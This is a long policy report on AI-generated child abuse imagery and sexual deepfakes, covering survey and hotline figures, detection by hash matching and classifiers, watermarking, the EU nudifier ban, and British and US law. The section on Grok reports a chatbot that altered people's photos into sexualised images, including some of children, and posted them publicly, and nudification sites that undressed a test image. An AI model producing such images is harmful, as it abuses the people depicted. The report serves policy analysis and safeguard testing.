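*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach et al., 2024) reports a survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries about sexual deepfakes. About 2.2% said they had been victims, and 1.8% admitted making, sharing or threatening to share such images. The survey predates the latest tools, so today's rates may well be higher.

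Surveys have their own errors, which matter most when the true number is small. If 1% of people misunderstand the question or tick the wrong answer, they could account for nearly half of a 2.2% victimisation rate. In a survey of 1,000 children, one in 25 means 40 children, so a few mistaken answers would change a national estimate by thousands. Surveys can also undercount, because people cannot report a fake they have never heard about, and some who do know are too ashamed to tell an interviewer.

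Report Remove offers a smaller but more direct measure. It received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed that sexual images of them were fake or manipulated, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. The count includes ordinary photo editing as well as AI. ESCB reports that the IWF had confirmed CSAM in 268 reports of suspected fakes by the end of June. This means the images were illegal, but not necessarily fake or made with AI.

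More children are also using Report Remove for every kind of image. The reports it acted on rose by at least half in 2025, so part of the increase in suspected fakes may come from children hearing about the service. Even so, suspected fakes more than doubled compared with the average half-year in 2025. AI tools are an obvious explanation, though the reports alone are not proof.

### Why there is no total

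Adding the figures would not give the number of AI-generated abuse images worldwide. The IWF and NCMEC may count the same picture, since both receive material from international companies and other hotlines. Neither can count pictures that remain on an offender's computer. Combining reports with survey results would be worse, because a report may contain hundreds of images of one victim, while a survey counts that victim once.

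Researchers also lack basic information about the wider problem. Tech Times UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Soar 8,400%* (2026) notes that only 22 of the 103 countries and areas in Childlight's 2026 index had representative surveys covering both offline and technology-facilitated child abuse. Childlight's estimate that at least 300 million children a year suffer technology-facilitated sexual exploitation or abuse dates from 2024 and covers far more than AI, so it cannot be used to measure the scale of AI-generated abuse imagery.

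The data on imagery of adults is even poorer. American companies do not have to report NCII of adults to NCMEC, and analysts often cannot tell from a picture whether the person consented. Researchers have estimated the output of individual tools, such as Grok, but these estimates leave out every other tool and anything people generate on their own computers.

Asking similar samples of children the same survey question every year would be the most useful way to measure growth in the number of victims, because better detection by companies would not affect the answers. Researchers would still have to allow for children becoming more aware of deepfakes, and they would learn little about images of children who do not exist. For those images, the IWF could publish how many hours its analysts spend searching each type of site, so that readers could tell whether it was finding more AI-generated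 material or just looking for it more often.

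## How AI-generated abuse imagery is detected and why detection fails

Companies usually find abuse images by comparing files with images that analysts have already confirmed as illegal. This works well for photographs that have circulated for years, but it misses newly generated images because analysts haven't confirmed them yet. To find those, a company needs software that can judge unfamiliar pictures, people to check the results, and access to the places where people store or share them. Police then have to work out whether the child in the image is real and needs help. Testing models before release could prevent some of these images, but the most direct test, trying to generate them, is a crime.

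### Matching known images

In hash matching, a program calculates a short string of digits, called a hash or fingerprint, from a picture. The simplest kind of hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only identical files. A perceptual hash stays the same, or nearly the same, when a copy looks much like the original. Common methods divide the picture into squares, remove the colour and measure how light or dark each square is, according to *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025).

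Suppose a program divides a picture into eight squares and measures their brightness, on a scale from 0 to 100, as 90, 80, 30, 20, 70, 60, 40 and 10. The average is 50. The program writes 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for each darker one, giving the fingerprint 11001100. In a copy where every square is 10 points darker, the average falls to 40 and the fingerprint stays the same. If a caption brightens the seventh square in the original from 40 to 60, the fingerprint becomes 11001110. This differs in one place, so a program that allows one difference still matches the captioned copy to the original.

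A new picture with brightness values of 20, 70, 80, 30, 40, 90, 10 and 60 has the fingerprint 01100101, which differs from the original in four of the eight places. Unrelated pictures would differ in about that many places by chance, so the program finds no match.

Eight digits would be far too few in practice. There are only 256 possible fingerprints, and nine of them are within one digit of any given fingerprint, so about one in 28 unrelated pictures would match by accident. Real systems use much longer fingerprints, but somebody still has to set a limit on how many digits can differ. A looser limit catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures. Amazon used a very loose limit when it searched its training data, which is why it later withdrew almost all of its million reports.

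Facebook, Twitter and Reddit have used Microsoft's PhotoDNA, one of the best-known detection systems, to find known images automatically. Google has a similar tool for video. *CaseLinker* (2026), a paper on software for analysing child abuse cases, calls such systems highly effective at finding known material on a large scale but unable to detect new material. It adds that investigators cannot learn from a match who made the picture or who the child is.

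Hash matching compares an image's fingerprint with a list of fingerprints from confirmed abuse images. A fingerprint describes the pattern of light and dark in one picture, not its subject, so a newly generated image normally matches nothing on the list, even if it shows a victim whom analysts have known for years. Once an analyst has confirmed the image and added its fingerprint, services can find copies of it. Hash matching can therefore limit the spread of widely shared AI-generated images, but a model can produce new ones much faster than analysts can confirm them.

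British border officers face the same limit. A scan takes about 15 seconds to check a phone against the millions of files in the police's Child Abuse Image Database. If it finds a match, it alerts the officer without showing the picture, and it ignores everything else on the device. This is a considerable advantage for privacy, but the UK government acknowledges in its *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet that the scan will not detect abuse material missing from the database. The scan would therefore miss an offender who had only new AI-generated images.

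### Judging unfamiliar images

A classifier can assess a picture that nobody has seen before. Its developers train it on pictures that people have labelled as abusive or harmless, and it learns which visual patterns tend to go with each label. It then scores each new picture, and the company chooses the threshold score at which the program raises an alarm. As with hash matching, a lower threshold catches more abuse but produces more false alarms.

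Some judgements are hard even for people, such as whether someone in a picture is 17 or 19. With adults, a classifier can recognise nudity but cannot determine whether the person consented, so it is not much use for finding non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Hash matching suits NCII better because a platform can search for other copies once a victim reports one, but the victim first has to know that the picture exists.

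Little public evidence exists on how accurate CSAM classifiers are. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, said in November 2026 that it had "a high degree of confidence" in tools for detecting CSAM images, though not in tools for detecting other harms. Britain also has a procedure for accrediting such tools against official accuracy standards. The standards came into force only in September 2026, and Ofcom has not announced that any tool has met them, according to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026).

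Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if abuse images are rare among the pictures it checks. Suppose a platform scans one billion images, of which 1,000 (one in a million) are abusive. A classifier that catches 99% of them finds 990 and misses 10. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless images, it raises almost a million false alarms, and only about one alarm in a thousand is correct. The table shows how the result changes with a higher share of abusive images or a lower rate of false alarms. All the rates are illustrative.

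| Share of images that are abusive | False-alarm rate | Abusive images found | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.1% | 990 | About 1,000,000 | About 0.1% |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 990 | About 10,000 | About 9% |
| One in a thousand | 0.1% | 990,000 | 999,000 | About 50% |

Reviewing every alarm in the first row at ten seconds each would take about 2,800 hours, which a large platform could pay for. But strangers would have to look at about a million innocent pictures to find 990 abusive ones, and some of the innocent pictures would probably be intimate or show people's own children. If the platform reported every alarm without review, the police or a clearinghouse would have to sort through them instead.

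Classifiers are therefore most useful where abuse images are relatively common, as in the last row, or for deciding which reports a person should review first. They are also easier to justify for pictures that users have chosen to publish. Ofcom's new rules reflect this by requiring large platforms to use tools that can detect previously unseen CSAM, but only in content that users share publicly. The rules will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Ofcom is also extending hash matching to more sites, including pornography services, according to the IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*.

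### Marks that show where an image came from

A company can mark an image as AI-generated when its model produces it, rather than trying to work out the image's origin later. A watermark is a pattern of changes to many pixels, too small for a person to notice, that a matching detector can later check for. Signed metadata is a record attached to the file that can state which tool made the picture and when. The company's digital signature lets anyone who checks the record tell whether it is genuine and unchanged. Metadata can hold more information than a watermark, but it may get lost as the picture moves between services.

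Article 50(2) of the AI Act now requires providers of AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a "machine-readable format" so that others can detect them as artificial. The marking method must be effective, robust, reliable and compatible with other systems, as far as technically feasible. The duty does not cover tools that only help with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input. Systems on the EU market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A large company that fails to comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

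Platforms and the police can use a mark to identify a picture that an AI system produced or changed, and it may help them trace the service responsible. The mark does not indicate whether the picture is abusive. It also cannot rule out the involvement of a real child, because an AI-altered photograph of a real child may carry the same mark as an entirely synthetic picture.

The absence of a mark proves even less, because the picture could be a photograph or the output of a model that adds no marks. Open-weight models are the main gap. The marking duty can apply to a company that offers a system built on one, but a person who runs a copy at home controls the software, and the developer cannot make them keep marking switched on. Marks will therefore be more common on images from hosted services than on images that committed offenders make in private.

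### Finding out whether a child needs help

When an image has no reliable mark, someone has to judge by eye or with software whether it is AI-generated. Even IWF analysts often cannot tell unless they already know the victim.

Software can pick up traces that people miss. *Perceptual Classifiers* (2025) describes detectors built from programs that rate image quality and trained to separate real pictures from generated ones. In tests on two public collections, the detectors did better than earlier methods on pictures from models that were not in the training data, which matters because new image generators appear all the time. They need relatively little computing power, and many image-hosting sites already run similar quality checks. But they were less reliable than competing methods on pictures that had undergone some kinds of ordinary processing.

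These results are encouraging for a platform that wants to label AI pictures in general, but much less useful to a detective who needs to know whether a particular child is in danger. A photograph that a detector correctly identifies as altered by AI may still show real abuse.

Police who mistake a synthetic image for a real photograph may spend weeks looking for a child who does not exist, but the opposite mistake may leave a child with an abuser. It therefore makes sense to investigate doubtful cases as if the child were real, although this requires more resources as the number of AI-generated images grows.

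Companies do not always tell the police which reported images are AI-generated. Ó Ciardha and colleagues explain that some platforms label an image as AI-generated only when they are confident or when their own service made it, and that others do this inconsistently or not at all. They may lack the time or the technical information. Some also reasonably worry about wrongly labelling an image as AI-generated when a child may be in immediate danger. A label that gave the company's evidence and confidence would be more useful to the police than a yes or no.

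AI can also make genuine evidence harder to use. Investigators identify children and places from small details in a picture, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues warn that altering the picture with AI may erase or obscure those details. This could make a real victim harder to find, even if the police know she exists.

The uncertainty can also help offenders in court. The IWF describes a "deepfake defence", in which someone accused of abuse claims that genuine footage came from an AI model. In Britain this would not excuse possessing the footage, because AI-generated CSAM is also illegal. But it could create doubt about whether the accused abused a child, the more serious charge. Prosecutors may then need other evidence, such as data from the device or testimony from the victim.

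### Private messages

None of these tools works on a picture that a company cannot see. With end-to-end encryption, only the devices of the people in a conversation can decode the messages, so the company that carries them cannot compare the images with a list of fingerprints or run a classifier on them. This protects journalists, abuse victims and other users from criminals, hostile governments and the company itself, but it also protects people who share abuse images.

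Many other messaging services can read what their users send, but in the EU they need legal permission to scan it. The e-Privacy rules protect the confidentiality of communications, but a temporary regulation exempted services that voluntarily scanned for CSAM and grooming. The exemption was due to expire on 3 April 2026. The European Commission proposed extending it, but the European Parliament rejected the proposal on 26 March by 311 votes to 228, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*, and the exemption lapsed.

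The gap lasted more than three months. Parliament had wanted courts to review the scanning. It later accepted that this would be hard to arrange and asked only to exclude encrypted messages, as Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal* reports. EU governments agreed to the amended rule on 23 July. It now expires on 3 April 2028, according to CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that the rule excludes services including WhatsApp and Signal.

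The effect of the lapse would be difficult to measure from the number of reports. Before the exemption ended, several technology companies said they would continue to "take voluntary action", according to CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026). If the number of reports stayed level, that could mean that scanning made little difference or that companies had not stopped it.

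The governments argue that scanning helps identify victims, supports police investigations and stops images from spreading further. The Commission says companies' reports have played a critical role in finding abuse for more than fifteen years. Digital Watch's *EU moves to extend child abuse detection rules* reports the Commission's argument that offenders would find it easier to share images and groom children without the exemption. Children in abuse images also have a right to privacy, and circulating those images violates it. A fake nude shared in a class group chat can do great harm even if it never appears on a public page.

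Opponents of scanning object that it examines the private conversations of people who are not suspected of a crime. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, calls it "mass surveillance" and an illusion of security. He wants police to investigate actual suspects undercover, and public sites to be searched systematically for abuse material so that it can be removed at the source. This would direct investigations at people against whom there is some evidence, but police would have trouble finding offenders who stay in private groups and have never attracted suspicion.

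The temporary rule has critics on both sides of the detection debate. Nathalie Meurens of the European Child Sexual Abuse Legislation Advocacy Group, which campaigns for stronger detection, said temporary measures "cannot become the norm". The Commission proposed a permanent law in 2022 that would have made detection compulsory. Many child-protection groups supported it, while opponents called it "Chat Control". Negotiations on permanent rules are continuing.

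With a strict setting, hash matching can search private messages for known abuse images with few false alarms, so it exposes fewer innocent messages to human review. Detecting most new AI-generated images would require a classifier, whose false alarms could expose conversations that people expected to be private. The case for scanning private messages is therefore stronger for known abuse images than for newly generated ones, even though the new ones may be just as harmful.

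Client-side scanning is the main proposal for detecting abuse imagery on encrypted services. The user's own device would check a picture before encrypting and sending it. Martin reports that supporters see this as the only way to find CSAM on these services, while security researchers and privacy campaigners say it breaks the promise of encryption. The encryption would still work, but the sender could no longer count on the message staying between the people in the conversation. Apple announced such a system in 2021 and dropped it in 2022 after strong criticism.

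The EU's temporary rule does not cover scanning of end-to-end encrypted messages, and Ofcom says it has no power to regulate people's devices under the ordinary safety rules. Ofcom's guidance instead allows platforms to judge an encrypted group by visible information such as its profile picture and description. Ofcom admits that this may interfere significantly with users' privacy. A separate part of British law lets Ofcom order a company to use accredited technology to find CSAM, even in private messages, but Ofcom cannot do so until a tool has been accredited.

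### Testing models before release

Developers can often find out whether a model is dangerous by asking it to do the dangerous thing. But if a tester asks an image model for CSAM and the safeguards fail, the tester has made CSAM, which is a crime even if the purpose was to improve the safeguards. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) states that companies that want to test for CSAM, extreme pornography or NCII are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk". A company may therefore release a model without knowing whether its safeguards work, and learn about a failure from a hotline.

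In Britain, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the government to give authorised testers a defence against certain criminal charges. The testers may investigate whether somebody built or adapted a tool to produce illegal material, or test whether an ordinary model can produce it. An earlier version of the bill covered only investigations of tools for generating child abuse images. The final law also covers several offences involving extreme pornography and intimate images of adults.

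According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the testers could include AI developers and charities such as the IWF. Experts in AI and child safety are to help design safeguards that protect sensitive data, stop illegal images from leaking and support the researchers who view them. The government can charge fees, suspend an authorisation and impose conditions, and it can make breaking those conditions a crime punishable by a fine. These precautions are sensible because a successful test creates new abuse material, possibly resembling a real child.

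Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only gives ministers the power to set up the scheme. Testers have no defence under it until Parliament approves detailed regulations and the government authorises them to test. There was no sign by early December 2026 that this had happened. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners wanted more from the outset. Section 111 permits testing but does not require it, so a careless developer could choose not to apply.

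The scheme provides a defence only under British law, so a company that runs the same test on servers in another country may still commit a crime there. For an open-weight model, testers would also have to examine what it can do after retraining.

Without legal permission, researchers have to test indirectly. They can check separately whether a model can depict children and whether it can produce adult sexual content. A model that can do both may be able to combine them, but the test does not show how easily or how realistically. Creţu and colleagues' use of a child wearing glasses comes closer to testing the combination, and other researchers can check the work without handling illegal images, but the results may not carry over to CSAM.

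Even research that uses a harmless substitute for abuse imagery can affect real children. Creţu and colleagues used photographs from a young celebrity's public social media profiles to study how people adapt a model to depict a particular child. At the time, they believed the public posts showed that the child agreed to the pictures being public. They now say that researchers should ideally ask both the child and a parent. They also considered it unethical to send pictures of identifiable children to outside raters without consent.

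## Bans, removal duties and criminal law against abuse imagery

A law against abuse imagery can ban companies from offering tools that make it, require websites to take it down, or punish the people who make or share it. The EU has recently focused on banning the tools. The United States relies mostly on removal and criminal law, and Britain uses all three. The laws differ in whom they bind, so the same picture may lead to a fine for a company in one country and a prison sentence for the company's user in another.

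### The EU ban

The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not include a ban on nudification tools. The Council, which represents the member states, added one in March 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Parliament approved the final text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

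The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to Article 5, the AI Act's list of forbidden practices. The first, point (ba), covers AI systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The consent must be to the generation or manipulation itself, so agreeing to pose for a nude photograph does not count as consent to an AI version.

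The second ban, in point (bb), covers AI systems that generate or manipulate CSAM, as defined in an older EU directive. It has no exception for consent and doesn't require an identifiable child. It makes an exception for people whom national law permits to handle such material, including police and authorised testers.

A provider can break either rule in two ways. It can offer a system whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. Or it can offer a system for other purposes that meets all of these conditions:

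- the forbidden material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the way the system works;
- users can get it without significant technical modification;
- the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The rules also bind deployers, the AI Act's term for those who use an AI system in their work. A deployer breaks them only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. A shop that uses a badly protected image generator to make furniture advertisements does not break the rules, even if the generator's provider does.

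The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. The ban therefore does not seem to cover a teenager who uses AI at home to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image, even though this is one of the most common forms of the abuse. Such cases have to be dealt with under national criminal law. Digital Watch's *New Spanish bill targets AI misuse of images and voices* reports that EU countries are due to criminalise non-consensual sexual deepfakes by 2027.

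The ban on NCII is also narrower than its popular name suggests. According to the regulation's preamble, it does not cover cartoonish pictures, pictures of unidentifiable people, or realistic partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts. A fake picture of a colleague in a bikini is therefore outside the ban, even if it humiliates her. The ban also does not cover brightening an existing nude photograph, but it does cover making the photograph more explicit.

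The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky notes that for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A small nudification business with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000, which it might treat as a cost of doing business. An order to leave the market matters more to such companies than the fine.

### What counts as an adequate safeguard

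Article 5 does not define "reasonable and adequate", so a company could face a very large fine without knowing in advance whether its filters were good enough, and might block many lawful pictures to be safe. While lawmakers were still negotiating the ban, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported it on behalf of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in *Addition to the AI Act*, but warned that it needed careful design to avoid covering legitimate uses.

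Recital 12 of the amending regulation lists safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden material. They must also withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them, unless those attempts need significant technical modification. Tying the standard to the state of the art means it will rise as methods improve, whereas a fixed list would soon be out of date.

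That answers only part of the objection, because "sufficiently reduce" sets no numerical threshold. A filter that stops 99% of a million abusive requests still lets 10,000 through, and it is unclear whether a regulator would accept that. The Commission's draft guidelines on the bans are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies had to comply before the final version existed.

The uncertainty matters for general image generators and chatbots, but much less for nudification sites. Under Recital 12, a system intended for intimate imagery should reliably collect the depicted person's consent and be able to demonstrate it. A site that does neither has little basis for arguing that the law was too vague to follow.

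*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, raises different objections. It says lawmakers rushed the bans through in a law meant to simplify the AI Act, although Article 112 already provided a way to review the list of forbidden practices. It also points out that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU. The procedural complaint does not show that the bans are bad rules, but the export gap is real, since European tools can also be used against women outside Europe.

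### The first days of the ban

Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported with the researcher Benjamin Shultz that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible from at least two EU countries on the day the ban took effect. The sites are easy to use. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, describes how a user signs up with an email address, uploads an ordinary portrait and gets the first few pictures free.

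Shultz and Mantzarlis tested each site with a photorealistic AI-generated picture of a woman who does not exist, so the test pictures showed no identifiable person. Eight of the ten sites removed some of her clothing, and six undressed her completely without asking for payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026). The only safeguard was a box that users ticked to confirm they had consent. Ticking it is a statement by the user, not by the woman in the picture, and falls far short of what Recital 12 describes.

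NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the nine sites drew more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. Only one site, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. A single day is too short to judge how well the ban is enforced, but it shows that most of these businesses would not comply without enforcement.

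*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) explains that national authorities are the main enforcers of the ban. Some were not ready. Austria had still not named an authority, according to a press release from the Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026), and Ireland's AI Office was only five months old. The EU's AI Office supervises AI inside very large platforms and search engines, as well as systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. A small site that runs somebody else's open-weight model therefore usually falls to a national authority. These may be the hardest cases, since the owners are often abroad and difficult to identify.

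On the ban's first day, the Commission also took a more indirect route, using the Digital Services Act to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about the availability of nudification apps, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It asked whether they had assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and how they stopped people, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. These companies have EU offices and a lot to lose, and nudification businesses depend on them for customers, so this approach may well achieve more than pursuing each site separately.

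### Pictures that are already online

A ban on tools does not remove existing pictures. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures and similar material. They found that 50 members were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

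Manipulated sexual images of only eight members, all women, were online at the time. Other results were "gateway" pages that showed portraits or biographies of 22 members and linked to nudification tools. Many more were search records of pages whose content may have disappeared or never existed. The finding that one woman in six had some exposure is still alarming, but it does not mean that one in six had a fake nude online.

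EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing such pictures, while American and British rules now require removal within 48 hours. Shultz and colleagues also object that the EU relies on victims to find and report the images, and that its strictest duties apply to the largest platforms although most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites. A deadline alone would not solve the problem of these small sites, because a site that ignores the current law would probably ignore a deadline too. Their proposals for search engines, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars seem more promising, because these services can make a site hard to find or unprofitable without its cooperation.

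### British offences and removal rules

In Britain, AI-generated CSAM is illegal to make, possess or share. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool designed to generate CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. Possessing a model retrained for this purpose is therefore an offence even if police find no images. The Act does not criminalise an ordinary image generator just because someone could misuse it.

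Sharing a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent has been an offence since January 2024. Since February 2026 it has also been an offence to create one or ask somebody else to, even if nobody shares it. The newer offence covers private users, whom the EU ban leaves out. Parliament also used the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* to target the people who make and supply nudification tools.

Platforms have separate duties under Britain's Online Safety Act. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had weeks left to introduce measures to stop the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Removal may matter more to a victim than prosecution, since a trial can take years and will not get the image removed any sooner.

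### The American Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, was the first major US federal law against NCII. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. The ban also covers "digital forgeries", meaning fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic pictures. The maximum sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Prosecutors must also prove other facts, such as that publishing an adult's image caused harm or was meant to.

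The Act also requires websites and apps that mainly host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. The victim, or someone acting for them, must identify the image, state in good faith that it was published without consent, and give a signature and contact details. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies that it knows about. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up the process. Since then the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, has been able to act against platforms that don't comply.

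Civil liberties groups and some advocates for victims worry about false removal requests. The Act protects a platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith but gives the person who posted it no formal right of reply. With only 48 hours to decide, a cautious platform may delete journalism or consensual adult material. This risk is real, but a platform can restore a picture it deleted wrongly, whereas a fake nude may spread too widely to remove within days.

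The duty does not regulate how the picture was made. If a person creates a fake nude without publishing it, neither the offence nor the removal process applies. The company that supplied the tool may not be liable either, unless it also hosts or publishes the images.

### Synthetic images that nobody shares

The US Constitution makes private possession harder to punish than in Britain. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish someone just for having obscene material at home. The Court made an exception for child pornography in 1990, mainly because the market for it harms the children depicted. But in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a ban on realistic images made without real children, because their production had no victim.

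A Wisconsin case has tested how these decisions apply to generative models. Prosecutors accused Steven Anderegg of using an open-weight image model to make obscene pictures of children who did not exist, and of sending some to a 15-year-old boy. In February 2025 a federal judge relied on *Stanley* to dismiss the possession charge but let the production and distribution charges stand. The government appealed.

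The ruling covered only private possession of wholly synthetic material, and several federal appeals courts have refused to protect sexual images that use an identifiable child's face, because that child suffers harm. The government can also argue that the older decisions rest on an outdated assumption. In 2002 few people could make a synthetic image that an investigator would mistake for a photograph, but now such images can delay the search for real children. Abuse images have also been found in training data, which weakens the claim that production has no victim, though prosecutors may struggle to connect a particular output to a particular child.

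### State laws and attempts to override them

By August 2025, 45 American states had laws against AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM, according to the campaign group Enough Abuse. States have also gone further than the federal government against suppliers. For example, a 2025 California law makes it easier to sue anyone who knowingly helps a deepfake pornography service operate.

A broader campaign to stop states from regulating AI could affect these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to recommend a federal law that would override many of them.

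The executive order exempts child safety only from the recommended federal law, and the exemption does not mention the task force's lawsuits. It covers "child safety protections", which would presumably include a law against AI-generated CSAM but not necessarily one against fake nudes of adults. The administration has little reason to challenge either kind of law, since the President signed a law against NCII. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the states' rules stand unless Congress or a court overrides them.

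### Grok as a test case

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In late 2025, a user could reply to someone's photograph on X and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly beneath the original. Around Christmas, X also added a button for editing pictures. The person in the photograph did not have to agree. Users asked Grok to put women in bikinis or transparent clothing and to change their poses, and some asked for the same changes to pictures of children. An ordinary nudification site leaves the user to distribute the picture, whereas Grok also published it.

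The best-known estimate of the scale came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the about 4.6 million pictures that Grok had produced over 11 days, and estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. *The New York Times* estimated that Grok had posted 4.4 million images in nine days and that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women.

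The sexualised share was about 65% in one estimate and 41% in the other. The difference is probably mostly due to what each counted, since the campaign group included men and children and used a broad definition that covered swimwear. The estimate for children rests on only about 100 pictures in the sample, so chance alone could have made it about a fifth too high or too low. Neither figure is a count of victims or of illegal images, and some pictures may show people who consented or who do not exist. A much stricter definition would still leave a very large number of sexualised images.

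X at first held its users responsible. In a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), the company said anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content "will suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers, which critics described as charging for abuse. About a week later it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. The speed of these changes suggests that X could have made them before launch.

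These measures did not end the problem. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated images still on the Grok platform.

Authorities used many different laws against the companies:

| Authority | Action in early 2026 | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Temporarily blocked Grok | National rules on online content |
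| Ofcom (Britain) | Opened an investigation of X | Duties on illegal content in the Online Safety Act |
| California's attorney general | Investigated xAI and demanded that it stop | State laws, including those on deepfake pornography |
| European Commission | Opened formal proceedings against X | Duty to assess and reduce systemic risks under the Digital Services Act |
| French prosecutors | Searched X's offices in Paris | Criminal law, including offences involving CSAM and sexual deepfakes |
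| Irish and British data protection authorities | Opened investigations | Data protection law |

Data protection law applies because a fake nude of a real woman uses her personal data. Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about genai enabled nonconsensual deepfakes* describes a joint statement in which 61 privacy authorities reminded AI companies of their legal duties and expressed particular concern about image tools built into social networks.

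The blocks were the fastest response, but they also cut off everyone who used Grok lawfully. The investigations have been slower. Ofcom's inquiry followed reports of sexual deepfakes of adults and minors, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). It appears to have still been open in mid-October, when Ofcom published *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026). Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. The Digital Services Act sets no deadline for the Commission to finish its proceedings.

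By December 2026, the scandal's clearest lasting result was new law. Britain brought its offence of creating sexual deepfakes into force within weeks, and the Council proposed the EU ban after two months.

### Did the AI Act's systemic-risk duties matter?

None of the actions in the table relied on the AI Act's systemic-risk duties, although xAI had signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. The Commission could not fine companies for breaching those duties until seven months after the scandal.

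Even with full powers, the Commission would have faced a difficult case. xAI could have relied on the strict reading of "specific", since cheap apps had been undressing people in photos for years. Grok's images also came from a generator that xAI had developed separately from its main language model, and it is unclear whether that generator was large enough to count as a model with systemic risk.

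The Digital Services Act avoids both difficulties. The Commission only had to ask whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to a very large platform. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act keep the platform's risk assessment as the "first point of entry" when AI is part of such a service, although the AI Office can still enforce the AI Act afterwards.

The new Article 5 ban would have been more useful against Grok's pictures than the systemic-risk duties, because it requires no proof of advanced capabilities. Nude and sexually explicit pictures of real people were a foreseeable result of Grok's design, and its safeguards were plainly weak. But many of the pictures showed women in bikinis, which the ban does not cover, so a company could obey it and still allow much of what happened on X that winter.

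### What prohibition can and cannot reach

Prohibition works best against identifiable companies with an office and other business to protect. X changed Grok within weeks after several governments threatened it. App stores, search engines and payment companies are in a similar position, although the law mostly applies to them through their duties as intermediaries rather than through Article 5.

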